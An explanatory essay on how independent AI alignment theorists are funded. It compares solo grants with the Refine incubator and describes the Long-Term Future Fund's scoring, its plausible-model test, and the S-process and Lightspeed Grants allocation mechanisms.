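# Grants to independent alignment theorists compared with research incubators

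## Grants to individual theorists and the incubators they are compared with

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Most people who work on it are employed by companies that train models, universities, government institutes or nonprofits, while a smaller number work alone. Since 2018, a handful of charitable funds have paid individuals to work on theoretical alignment questions of their own choosing, usually for six months to a year at a time. In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company in London, tried to produce the same kind of researcher through an incubator called Refine. It brought five people together for three months so that each could develop a research direction before seeking funding for it.

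### Conceptual research and agent foundations

Both arrangements existed mainly to support conceptual alignment research, which is work on what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like, done mostly by argument and mathematics. Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) distinguishes this from applied research, which tests ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as reinforcement learning to alignment questions. Shimi, who later ran Refine, thought the field needed both, because theory alone would give people a good abstract account but no way to build anything from it in time, and experiments alone would let them build and study models without knowing what to be careful of.

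Agent foundations is the part of conceptual research that seeks a mathematical theory of agents, covering their goals, their reasoning and their place in the world. One of its questions is what it means for a system to have goals. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps signalling to its boiler even when the boiler is broken, whereas a person saving for a house responds to a setback by looking for a second job or a cheaper town. If a theorist could state exactly what the person has and the thermostat lacks, other researchers could ask whether a trained AI system has it too, and whether the system's goal would stay the same as it grew more capable. A common starting point treats an agent as something that maximises a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Researchers still disagree about how well that describes any real agent, including people.

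### Why theory costs little

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes a theorist's day in this area as reading mathematics books, pacing around and thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair sees no use for experiments in this work. The powerful agents that the theory concerns do not exist yet, building one to test a theorem would be far too dangerous, and in Altair's view present models do not show the phenomenon in question. Altair prefers to compare the work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing set out in 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed.

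Theoretical alignment work needs little funding beyond a salary. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) describes doing this work on grants. John Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the following year, and received a first grant in late 2019. By 2021 Wentworth's income was about $90,000 a year, and each grant application took about a day to write. Experimental alignment work has more expenses. The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with partners including OpenAI and Microsoft, pays for computing power and collaboration as well as people's time, because it aims to test ideas at scale.

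Wentworth also thought that theorists could work alone because the field has no paradigm. In a dialogue about how fields form, Alex Altair and Elizabeth consider one meaning of the word, a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. Alignment has no such set. Wentworth compares it to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. In such a field, a newcomer working independently of a senior researcher's programme may notice what the programme missed. But a theorist who shares few assumptions with other theorists has to write at length about why the problem matters and why these tools might work on it. Wentworth points out that the same writing persuades funders.

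### Why theory is hard to judge

A funder who pays an engineer to raise a model's score on a test can check the score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts alignment research by how it can be evaluated. Researchers can evaluate some of it by experiment and some by formal methods such as proof. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither helps much. Agent foundations is also hard to evaluate, even though mathematicians can check its theorems, because a correct proof doesn't show whether its definitions describe anything people will ever build, which is what a funder most needs to know.

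The same trouble affects the choice between projects. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One of its examples is deciding how to divide resources among research directions. The paper is about the risk of handing alignment research to AI agents, but grant committees make this kind of decision too.

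Feedback from other researchers could make up for some of this, but it comes slowly or not at all. Shimi found that machine learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual work. Workshops accepted some, but a workshop paper does little for anyone seeking an academic job. Most conceptual research therefore appears as posts on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where comments take the place of referees' reports. Wentworth warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts that do not look promising, and advised newcomers to write to them directly and ask for feedback. Feedback may improve, because in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders described below, recommended $170,000 for a new venue called The Alignment Journal.

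A reader from outside the field questioned whether the work matters at all, in a comment on Altair's essay that was longer than the essay. The reader argued that experiments are how people find out whether a piece of mathematics describes the world. Researchers can study humans and AI models that sometimes behave like agents, and the reader saw no reason to expect a theory of agents that explains neither to hold for the first very capable system. The reader also thought that Turing's case misleads, because people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Someone else replied with examples of ideas that began in thought or mathematics, including Galileo's relativity and Landauer's limit on the energy needed for computing, and added that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were. The critic answered that those ideas came close to the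 truth only after experiments had corrected them.

The critic is right that people are the clearest examples of agents, so a theory of agents that no observation of people could contradict would be hard to believe about machines. Theorists do not each need to run experiments, as long as somebody can say what observation would count against the theory, and a funder can reasonably ask an applicant for that. Beyond this, funders of this work tend to rely on hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed greatly.

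### What each arrangement supplies

A solo grant funds one independent researcher, someone who lives on grants and pursues their own research without an employer or supervisor. It is usually a stipend for 6 to 12 months. An incubator is a short programme that brings a cohort together and helps each member form their own research direction. An apprenticeship programme matches each participant with a mentor to work within that mentor's research. The best-known apprenticeship programme in alignment is SERI MATS, later called MATS.

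| | Solo grant | Incubator (Refine) | Apprenticeship programme (SERI MATS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A stipend | A stipend, travel and housing | Usually a stipend |
| Time | 6 to 12 months | 3 months | 8 weeks in its early form |
| Peers | Whoever the grantee can find | A cohort of five | A larger cohort |
| Mentors | None | One generalist, who comments on the participant's own ideas | An established researcher with a line of work to join |
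| Place to work | The grantee's own | The host's offices | Usually a shared office |
| Administration | The grantee's job | The host's job, for three months | The organisers' job, while the programme lasts |

Individual grantees are self-employed, which adds administrative work. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Oliver Habryka (2023) invited individuals to apply for funding. The application form asked them to budget for self-employment taxes, and one reader objected that working out their tax position would take longer than the one to two hours the whole application was supposed to need. Grants to individuals also create administrative work for funders. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh (2026) counts them among the legally complex grants that took up disproportionate time.

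The case for the incubator rests on the mentor row. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) starts from a premise that Wentworth would accept, that nobody has a full solution and the field needs people attacking the problem from many more angles. It then finds fault with both existing routes. Newcomers who start alone know nobody and get almost no feedback, so they lose motivation or drift away from the core of the problem. Those who join a mentor get feedback, but they also adopt the mentor's view of the problem and then struggle to see it any other way. Refine was meant to give newcomers feedback without steering them toward a particular view, through a mentor who had no research programme of their own to staff.

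An incubator may not be able to support new researchers without influencing how they see the alignment problem. Refine opened with two weeks of reading and debate on how to think about alignment, and a mentor who decides which ideas are worth pursuing will pass on some view of the problem, even without meaning to.

### The funders

Five funders or funding platforms appear repeatedly below. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of a group of charitable funds called EA Funds, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, many of them to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the evaluation of applications for wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Lightspeed Grants was a faster spin-off from that fund, which Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened to individuals as well as organisations. Lightcone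 also runs Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors can share the cost of a project and choose whose judgement to follow. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which also accepts applications from individuals without an introduction.

Unlike the others, the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs its money to organisations, so a theorist usually needs a charity to receive it. In the 2026 round, for example, the Good Forever Foundation received a total of $207,000 from two donors for James Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, likewise received $500,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program.

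These funders also share people. Tallinn's money is distributed through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons. Habryka helped judge applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, served on the Long-Term Future Fund, and started both Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons. A theorist rejected by one funder therefore may not get a fully independent review from the next, although Habryka made sure that no Lightspeed Grants evaluator had also evaluated in the adjacent round of its parent fund.

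### Dates, 2017 to 2026

- **2017:** The Long-Term Future Fund begins, at a time when few other funders make grants in AI safety.
- **March 2019:** The fund pays $875,150 to 21 grantees after an open call for applications, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) sets out.
- **Late 2019:** The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started that year with about $2 million, runs a round with six evaluators and the S-process, an algorithm that turns several people's judgements into grant amounts. The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) names five of the six. Wentworth receives a first grant at about the same time.
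- **April 2022:** Shimi announces Refine.
- **August to October 2022:** Refine's only cohort takes place, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund.
- **November 2022:** Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores the programme at none out of five on its original target and rules out another cohort for the foreseeable future.
- **June 2023:** Lightspeed Grants opens with a budget of $5 million.
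- **2026:** The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round allocates $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its own estimate.
- **Summer 2026:** Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, opens a first round that expects to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with recommendations due by 22 October.
- **August 2026:** The Long-Term Future Fund announces its closure, and the Transformative AI Fund launches.

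### Two questions

Refine's score does not show whether programmes produce better theory than direct grants to theorists, because no one has held solo grantees to Refine's target of producing a researcher with a radically new agenda within three months. Solo grantees have also often published for a year or more before winning a grant, as Wentworth had, while a programme may take people at an earlier stage. A fair comparison would need to estimate what each person would have done, or what others would have found, without the grant or the programme.

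If solo grantees fall behind mainly because they are isolated, lacking a desk, company and a few critical readers, a funder can provide these without running a programme and leave the choice of problem to the grantees. An office will not help much if they fall behind because they chose the wrong problem and nobody told them.

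## How the Long-Term Future Fund judged an application

A theorist applying to the Long-Term Future Fund for a solo grant went through the same procedure as someone who wanted to run a conference or do a doctorate in biology. One fund manager investigated the application, other managers could score it, and the fund paid if the average score was high enough. Theory was harder to score than most things because managers often disagreed with the research and sometimes couldn't fully follow it.

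### From application to payment

The fund took applications in rounds until 2021. In early 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) accepted them for about a month, then for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) announced a change to rolling applications. EA Funds invited people to apply at any time for $1,000 to $500,000, and offered anonymity to anyone who wanted it.

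Applicants described their project, proposed a budget and gave evidence that they could do the work. Degrees and earlier research counted, but a remarkable application could also serve as evidence in itself (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Applicants did not have to share the fund's concern for the long-term future. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the managers accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those they did not reject at first sight, so they turned down about a quarter without a full evaluation.

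The fund gave each remaining application to one manager, called the principal investigator, who read it closely and could interview the applicant, read their earlier work, and ask referees or outside experts about them. The manager then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh wrote in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) that other managers could then add their own scores, and that the fund approved the grant if the average beat a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 when they wrote.

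Because the fund averaged the scores, a proposal that one manager loved could lose to one that everybody mildly liked. Suppose one manager gave a theory proposal 5 and two others gave it 1. With an average of 2.3, the proposal would have been funded in summer 2022 but not a year later. The managers knew that averaging fit poorly with hits-based giving. In December 2020, when the fund answered questions from the public (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), one manager wanted to review past grants whose scores had varied widely. The review might show whether the fund should follow consensus or fund anything that at least one manager was excited about.

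The principal investigator also set the size of the grant. A common method was to estimate what the applicant would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live, and offer about 70% of it. If the applicant had asked for close to that amount, they got what they requested. Otherwise the investigator considered changing the amount, more often downward than upward, and the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the result. Habryka aimed to pay enough that good people would not all leave for industry, but not so much that the fund attracted people who mainly wanted an unsupervised salary.

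Theorists' stipends varied widely under this method. The grants below come from the list that Bergal and colleagues published, and each monthly figure is the grant divided by the number of months it covered.

| Theorist | Decided | Sum | Term | Per month | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | September 2022 | $180,000 | 12 months | $15,000 | Applications of natural abstraction |
| Johannes C. Mayer | November 2022 | $24,000 | 6 months | $4,000 | Turning intuitions about goals and wanting into concepts for computational systems |
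| Tamsin Leake | February 2023 | $30,000 | 6 months | $5,000 | Formal alignment and agent foundations |
| Matt MacDermott | March 2023 | $24,000 | 3 months | $8,000 | Agent foundations, after SERI MATS |
| Vanessa Kosoy | April 2023 | $100,000 | 24 months | About $4,200, half of a stipend | The learning-theoretic agenda |
| Iván Godoy | April 2023 | $6,000 | 6 months | $1,000 | Study and research, tentatively in agent foundations, and starting a local group in Buenos Aires |

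Approved applications then went to due diligence. In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity to which EA Funds belonged, did this by checking each recommendation against its charitable purposes. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a related fund with some of the same managers, follows the same sequence. Its threshold is likely between 2.5 and 3, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

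The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back in 29 days. The median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions took, and an applicant who has no employer may go a month without income if the answer is late. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had not stayed fast and reliable as applications increased.

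Grantees had to report how they spent the money. The managers examined the research in detail only if the person applied again, because most grants were too small to justify the effort. They also did not record formal forecasts of what a grant would achieve. Habryka had tried forecasting at LessWrong and found that a useful set of forecasts took five to ten hours to write. Renewals had to meet a higher standard than first grants, since the managers were willing to try something unlikely once but did not want to keep funding it if it was plainly failing.

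### The reasons managers gave for theory grants

In November 2019 the fund gave $30,000 to Daniel Demski for independent research on agent foundations. (Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is a different person.) The application described a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory. The paper would first assume that an agent who knew exactly which world it was in would prefer some actions to others. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of consistency conditions on preferences, would then turn those preferences into numerical utilities within each world. To combine the worlds, the paper would use Pareto improvements, changes that make things better in some world and worse in none. A version of the complete class theorem would then yield a prior, a set of probabilities over the worlds. Demski expected the theorem to make at least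 one of the axioms unnecessary.

Habryka (2019) did not assess any of this in the published explanation, but reported that Demski had attended MIRI's summer programmes, had developed directions there that several researchers were excited about, and had good references from the people involved. The explanations in that round were short because the fund was busy with internal restructuring. Wentworth's first grant came in the same round and was also for $30,000. Habryka gave similar reasons for it, and added that Wentworth had been posting on the Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had engaged with the ideas.

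References mattered even more in Vanessa Kosoy's case. Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment from the theory of what algorithms can learn. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave Kosoy $100,000 that November. Habryka admitted to not fully understanding the agenda, and asked researchers at MIRI, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers about it. Almost all of them thought it worth pursuing and wanted Kosoy to have the money, though not all thought it the most promising direction in the field. Habryka also knew some of Kosoy's other research and had read many of Kosoy's critiques of other people's work. Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in the round.

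Kosoy received another $100,000 in April 2023, with MIRI paying the other half of the stipend. Habryka still had not engaged much with Kosoy's central agenda and had found nobody who could explain it straightforwardly. He guessed that the work would expose confusions in how researchers expect machine intelligence to behave, but warned that he had relied so heavily on other people that his guess deserved little trust.

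The fund was most confident about John Wentworth's application. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the managers reported giving him $35,000 to work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that a trained AI model would probably arrive at concepts similar to those people use to summarise the world, such as "tree" or "car", because these concepts are natural. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score of 5, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Even if the fifth manager had given −5, the average would have been 3, above the 2023 threshold of 2.9.

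Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at MIRI, wrote up the reasons for funding Wentworth. Hubinger was excited about the project because it would help researchers understand how models work inside and bear on whether a model might turn out aligned without much special effort. But Hubinger would have funded Wentworth even without liking the project, believing that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel free to pursue ideas that other people find unexciting. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI were keen for the work to continue.

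Alex Flint received $80,000 in July 2021, after about a year of independent work, to study optimisation, knowledge and agency. Flint wanted to find assumptions that AI researchers make without noticing, so that they could decide whether to keep them. Habryka rated this among the best work any independent researcher had produced, and argued that it protects the field from researchers replacing a vague, hard problem with an easier one that resembles it and getting credit for solving that. Habryka sometimes thought Flint had lost something important in simplifying a problem, but found this useful too, because it showed where the important part was. This explanation discusses the research more directly than the other three.

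Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine, received $60,000 in the same round as Wentworth's second grant, to spend a year on work that included formalising goal-directedness. Adam Gleave, the fund manager responsible for the grant, applied a high standard to long-term solo research. Shimi met it partly because he had a doctorate and about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger, who took no part in the vote because the two worked together. Gleave doubted that anybody would find a definition of goal-directedness that everyone accepted, but thought the attempt would reveal hidden assumptions.

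These managers relied on people who already knew the applicant's work. For agent foundations, many of those people were at MIRI, because hardly anyone else could read the mathematics and judge whether it was promising. But MIRI's researchers had staked their own careers on this kind of theory, so they were better placed to judge which theorists were good than whether the theory was worth paying for. Outsiders without such references had a harder time, but they could still get funded. Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who was unknown to all the managers and had little record in AI safety, asked for $2,491 to write about how altruism evolved in humans. The fund made the grant because Hubinger liked the question and was impressed in conversation, and the small sum meant the standard was slightly lower.

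### The plausible-model test

After talking with Hubinger, Wentworth described a funding test in a 2021 guide for independent researchers. By this test, research deserves funding if it would be valuable were some plausible model of the alignment problem true, even if the evaluator thinks that model is wrong or doesn't expect the research to succeed.

Hubinger applied something close to this in the May 2021 round, when David Reber asked for $3,273 to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had described mathematically in a paper. Hubinger suspected that the paper's guarantees would not hold for deep learning, because developers cannot control precisely what kind of agent their training produces. The fund made the grant anyway, largely because Cohen had a good record and wanted the work done. Habryka reasoned in a similar way about Alexander Turner,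 who proved theorems about when AI systems would seek power and later studied how training gives a system its values. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with most of Turner's research directions, yet counted the grants to him among the fund's best because Turner kept producing more insight than he had expected. Habryka also thought it more important to encourage researchers who might prove an evaluator wrong than those whose results the evaluator could already predict.

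The test makes most sense in a field with no agreed methods. Suppose an evaluator believes that the danger comes from the details of how developers train models, and an applicant wants to prove theorems about ideal agents. An evaluator who votes according to their own beliefs will reject every such applicant, and a committee of like-minded evaluators will fund only one kind of research. Under the test, the evaluator instead asks whether an informed person could reasonably hold the applicant's view. Agent foundations passes, and so do approaches that contradict it.

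But the plausible-model test cannot rank applications. Almost any coherent research programme would be valuable if its author's picture of the problem were right, so ten applications may pass when the fund can afford three. The test also doesn't assess the applicant. Thomas Larsen, another manager, evaluated a team's application by asking whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. The test addresses only the first question. Evaluators can also find a model plausible merely because it is well written or because their friends believe it, so a theory that describes nothing real could pass for years.

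Managers therefore relied mostly on the applicant's record and references to filter applications. Hubinger's "tenure" was for people who had already shown they could do good work. For other applicants, managers usually relied on their own opinion of the project. Zhang described a typical applicant near the line as a recent graduate of a leading university whose mentor is excited about the project, while the managers and their advisers are not. Such an application tended to score slightly below the 2.5 threshold, even though the work was valuable under the mentor's model. When the fund described itself in 2023, it also stressed unusual projects that its managers personally believed in, a different standard from the one Wentworth reported.

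Wentworth advised applicants to say what they think the field's main problems are and how they are going to solve them. This suits the test because it gives the evaluator the applicant's model of why the research matters. An applicant who writes only that they will study abstraction leaves the evaluator to guess why that matters. A stated problem and proposed solution also give a sceptical reader something to check when the grant ends.

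### What fell on either side of the line

From January 2022 to April 2023 the fund made 327 grants totaling $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money for this kind of work became scarcer. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year, by number rather than by dollars.

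In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund held $992,870, about a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the applications above its bar. Two theorists with equally good proposals could therefore get different decisions if one applied nine months after the other.

Zhang and Parikh tried to show donors what more money would buy. They ranked six months of applications by average score, worked out how far down the list each budget would reach, and combined real applications into fictional ones to represent each level. In one example, a computer science PhD who had already received a grant to learn machine learning safety, without substantial results, wanted $85,000 for a year to move into agent foundations. The fund would have needed about $7.5 million for six months to pay for this, which corresponds to the old threshold of 2.0. By August 2023 the application would have failed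 by a wide margin.

Even with only $100,000 to spend in six months, the fund would have supported the applicant at the other end of the list. This person had a doctorate in theoretical computer science and strong recommendations, lived somewhere inexpensive, and wanted $55,000 for a year of independent work on new ways in which advanced models fail. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that managers marked down agent foundations. The disappointing earlier grant probably hurt the first applicant most, because the fund set a higher bar for returning applicants. Zhang and Parikh also cautioned that the scores were imprecise except near the threshold, because managers were mainly judging whether an application would reach it.

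In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. None was in conceptual alignment research. The closest was a $60,000 request for six months of independent work on deception in language models, from someone with publications at major machine learning venues. A reader complained that the post left out which cases the fund had accepted. The complaint is fair, because a theorist would want that information to judge their chances.

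The fund published less reasoning about each grant as it grew. In the report covering 2022 and early 2023, only 15 of the 327 grants had a written explanation. Wentworth's largest grant, $180,000 in September 2022, received a single line. Some grantees had asked for privacy, but the main cause was the number of grants. Outsiders can therefore study the managers' judgement best for the years when the fund made the fewest grants.

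### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

Parikh, who had led the fund, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, cautioning that other managers might see things differently. The fund had always depended on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, and only a little on grants. Those people now had other work that seemed more useful, such as Habryka's on Lightcone Commons. Parikh did not think hiring full-time evaluators would solve the problem, because people who read applications all day have little contact with the work itself. Without that contact, they struggle to form the deep convictions needed to back a good idea that nobody else thinks is good.

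The other reason was legal. A charity has to show that its money serves its charitable purposes, which is easier with a grant to another charity than with a stipend to one person working at home. In 2023, the fund's lawyers asked for sections in its public report on who was eligible, how it set stipends and why paying people to learn served a charitable aim. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy took up time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and over the years this influenced what Parikh was willing to consider. Parikh called the trade-off reasonable for the charity but did not personally want to keep making it.

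That difficulty directly affects independent theorists. The fund has still made hundreds of payments to individuals, but the difficulty adds legal work to each grant, and a $6,000 stipend for six months of mathematics can take as much legal work as a much larger grant.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million was to go to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched to replace the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund has a new name because Parikh thought the old fund's record belonged to particular people and a new team should earn its own. Like the old fund, it takes applications at any time and expects most grants to return little. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, which covers the amounts Demski, Kosoy, Wentworth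 and Flint received between 2019 and 2021.

The new fund is staffed differently. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, and was hiring a full-time associate to spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Applicants may get faster answers, which the old fund had struggled to provide, but a theorist is less likely to be evaluated by someone like Hubinger, who did alignment research for a living. This may matter less than it seems, because even Habryka had to ask other people about Kosoy's agenda, and the new team can ask them too.

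The new fund's emphasis on organisations is a larger change for theorists. EA Funds expects large new donations from people who have grown rich from AI, and cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in additional intended giving. It argues that the field has many fellowships and courses to train people but too few organisations to hire them. Small early grants can help fill that gap, because a first $25,000 may determine whether someone tries to start an organisation.

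This is a persuasive argument about where large sums can go, but it has little bearing on whether theory is worth funding, since a theorist needs little beyond a stipend. Theorists remain eligible as individuals starting new projects, and a first-time applicant like Demski would fit that description well. Someone in the fifth year of the same agenda, as Kosoy was when the second $100,000 came through, would fit it less well, because the fund is mainly for early-stage work rather than steady support for proven researchers.

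## How Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons divide money

Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons let each evaluator direct a share of the money, so a theorist can get a full grant if one evaluator ranks the proposal highly and the others think it worthless. Both use versions of the S-process, the algorithm the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used in its rounds since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, so a theorist needed most of the voters to think fairly well of the proposal.

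### The S-process step by step

The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funders can change their inputs and see where the money would go before anyone commits to a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a round with six evaluators, called recommenders, and two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

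1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, called a marginal value function. It shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. A theorist's first $40,000 might be worth a lot per dollar because it buys a year of work, and the dollars after that might be worth almost nothing.
2. Each funder draws the same kind of curve for the evaluators, to show how much money the funder wants each of them to direct.
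3. The algorithm lets the evaluators allocate in turns. On each turn, an evaluator's money goes to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most.
4. The evaluators vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and redraw their curves. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.
5. The funders make last adjustments. They may also make grants that the algorithm did not recommend.

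Suppose the funders trust two evaluators, A and B, with $50,000 each. A theorist asks for $40,000 and a research team asks for $100,000. A values each dollar to the theorist at 9 and each dollar to the team at 5, while B values them at 0 and 6. Each evaluator gives $10,000 per turn. For four turns, A pays the theorist and B pays the team. The theorist then has the full $40,000, so on the fifth turn A and B both give their last $10,000 to the team.

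| | Theorist | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Evaluator A's value per dollar | 9 | 5 |
| Evaluator B's value per dollar | 0 | 6 |
| Average value | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Grant if evaluators take turns | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Grant if the fund follows the average | $0 | $100,000 |

A committee that followed the average would fund the team first, and the team would use up the whole budget. A alone could change that result only by valuing the theorist above 11.

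Averages also depend on how generously each person scores. If B scored more harshly and gave the team 3, with the theorist still at 0, the theorist would win with an average of 4.5 to the team's 4, even though B would still prefer the team. Turn-taking gives the same grants either way, because the algorithm uses B's scores only to decide where B's own money goes next.

Lightspeed Grants replaced the turns with refunds. As Habryka explained in a footnote to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the algorithm first works out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part. When several evaluators fund the same dollar of a request, they split its cost and get the rest back, so four evaluators who each give an organisation $1,000 get $750 back each. They spend the refunds on whatever they would fund next, and this repeats until the refunds are close to zero. In the example, A and B both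 fund the team's first $10,000, so each gets $5,000 back and gives it to the team again. The team ends up with $60,000 and the theorist with $40,000, as before.

A alone pays for the theorist under either method. If B had also wanted to fund the theorist, each would have paid $20,000, and A would have had $30,000 left for other projects instead of $10,000. An evaluator therefore pays a larger share of the cost when backing disputed research than when backing popular research.

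Sharing costs gives evaluators a reason to hide what they like. If A and B both want to fund a $20,000 project but A pretends not to, B pays for all of it and A saves $10,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, thinks that people can manipulate the system somewhat, but that this would be obvious to the others.

### What turn-taking does for disputed theory

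Evaluators who disagree about a theorist often disagree about the whole field. B may give a proposal zero because it seems confused, or because B thinks no theory of agents will help with AI systems trained on data. Under averaging, the second kind of zero counts against every agent foundations applicant, however good. Under the plausible-model test, which Hubinger described to Wentworth, evaluators deal with this by setting aside their own view of the alignment problem. Turn-taking lets B keep that view and vote accordingly, because it governs only B's share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about.

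Following the most enthusiastic evaluator risks funding a project that this person has overrated. Suppose a project is really worth 3, and six evaluators each misjudge it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. Their average score will be about 3, but the highest will usually be around 5.5. If the project were easier to judge and the standard deviation were 0.5, the highest score would be about 3.6. Conceptual research is among the hardest work to judge, so this process will tend to overfund it, just as averaging tends to underfund it.

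Evaluators may also be excited about people they know. Lightspeed chose about five evaluators, partly for their general reasoning ability and partly because their networks included applicants and the people applicants named as references. These connections help an evaluator judge whether a theorist is good. But they also give a theorist with a friend among the evaluators an advantage over a stranger with the same proposal, and the other evaluators cannot outvote the friend.

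Two things limit the damage if evaluator A is wrong about the theorist. A has a fixed budget, so funding the theorist means giving up the next-best project on A's own list. The evaluators also discuss their disagreements before the inputs become final, so B can try to change A's mind. An evaluator who fails to persuade the others can publicly disown a grant, and the fund marks that grant with an asterisk in its list. No evaluator did this in the second half of 2023.

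The funders' trust matters as much as the evaluators' scores. If the funders had given A $20,000 and B $80,000, the theorist would have received $20,000, half the request. If they had given A nothing, the theorist would have received nothing. Turn-taking protects a minority view only if some funder trusts someone who holds it.

### The 2023 Lightspeed round

After more than five years of making grants, Habryka thought that applicants deserved better. Application forms were needlessly complicated, and donors played what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would pay first. Someone with a small project might wait weeks or months for an answer to each application, which made it hard to try things out.

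The Lightspeed application took one to two hours, and applicants could fill it in together at weekly sessions. They could request between $5,000 and $5 million. Habryka promised most people an answer in 30 to 60 days, around the start of August 2023, and anyone who opted into "venture grants" an answer within 14 days. People could apply for just a salary if their work served the public clearly enough to satisfy the US tax authorities. For successful applicants who needed it, Hack Club Bank would act as fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money on behalf of a project without charitable status.

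Lightspeed called its speculation grants "venture grants." In a speculation grant, one trusted person with a budget can fund a project before the full round is decided, without anyone else's agreement. In its first round, Lightspeed borrowed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's existing speculation grantors and their budgets. Lightcone planned to review each venture grant afterwards and raise or cut the grantor's budget according to how much good the grant seemed to have done.

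At the parent fund, the evaluators can later add to a speculation grant made by a single grantor, but they cannot reduce it. If they recommend more, the applicant gets the difference. In the 2023 round, the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, had a speculation grant of $70,000. The evaluators recommended $4,000, and Topos was due to keep the $70,000.

More than 200 people asked for a venture grant. On 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, they learned by email that the venture grant period had ended and that a final decision would probably come on 14 August, with money by the end of the month. An applicant who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria wrote months later that no decision had arrived. Habryka found that an email sent on 8 August had bounced, and apologised.

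A critic writing from the applicants' side later called the round very good overall, but said that the name "Lightspeed" raised expectations that were hard to meet and that decisions took much longer than expected. The critic also found the S-process a strange choice for a fast fund, because as far as the critic knew nobody had ever run it quickly, and one missing input could hold up everything else. Still, the critic preferred Lightspeed's clear date to other funders' vague ones, and judged funders more by how late they were than by how long they took, because uncertainty was the real problem.

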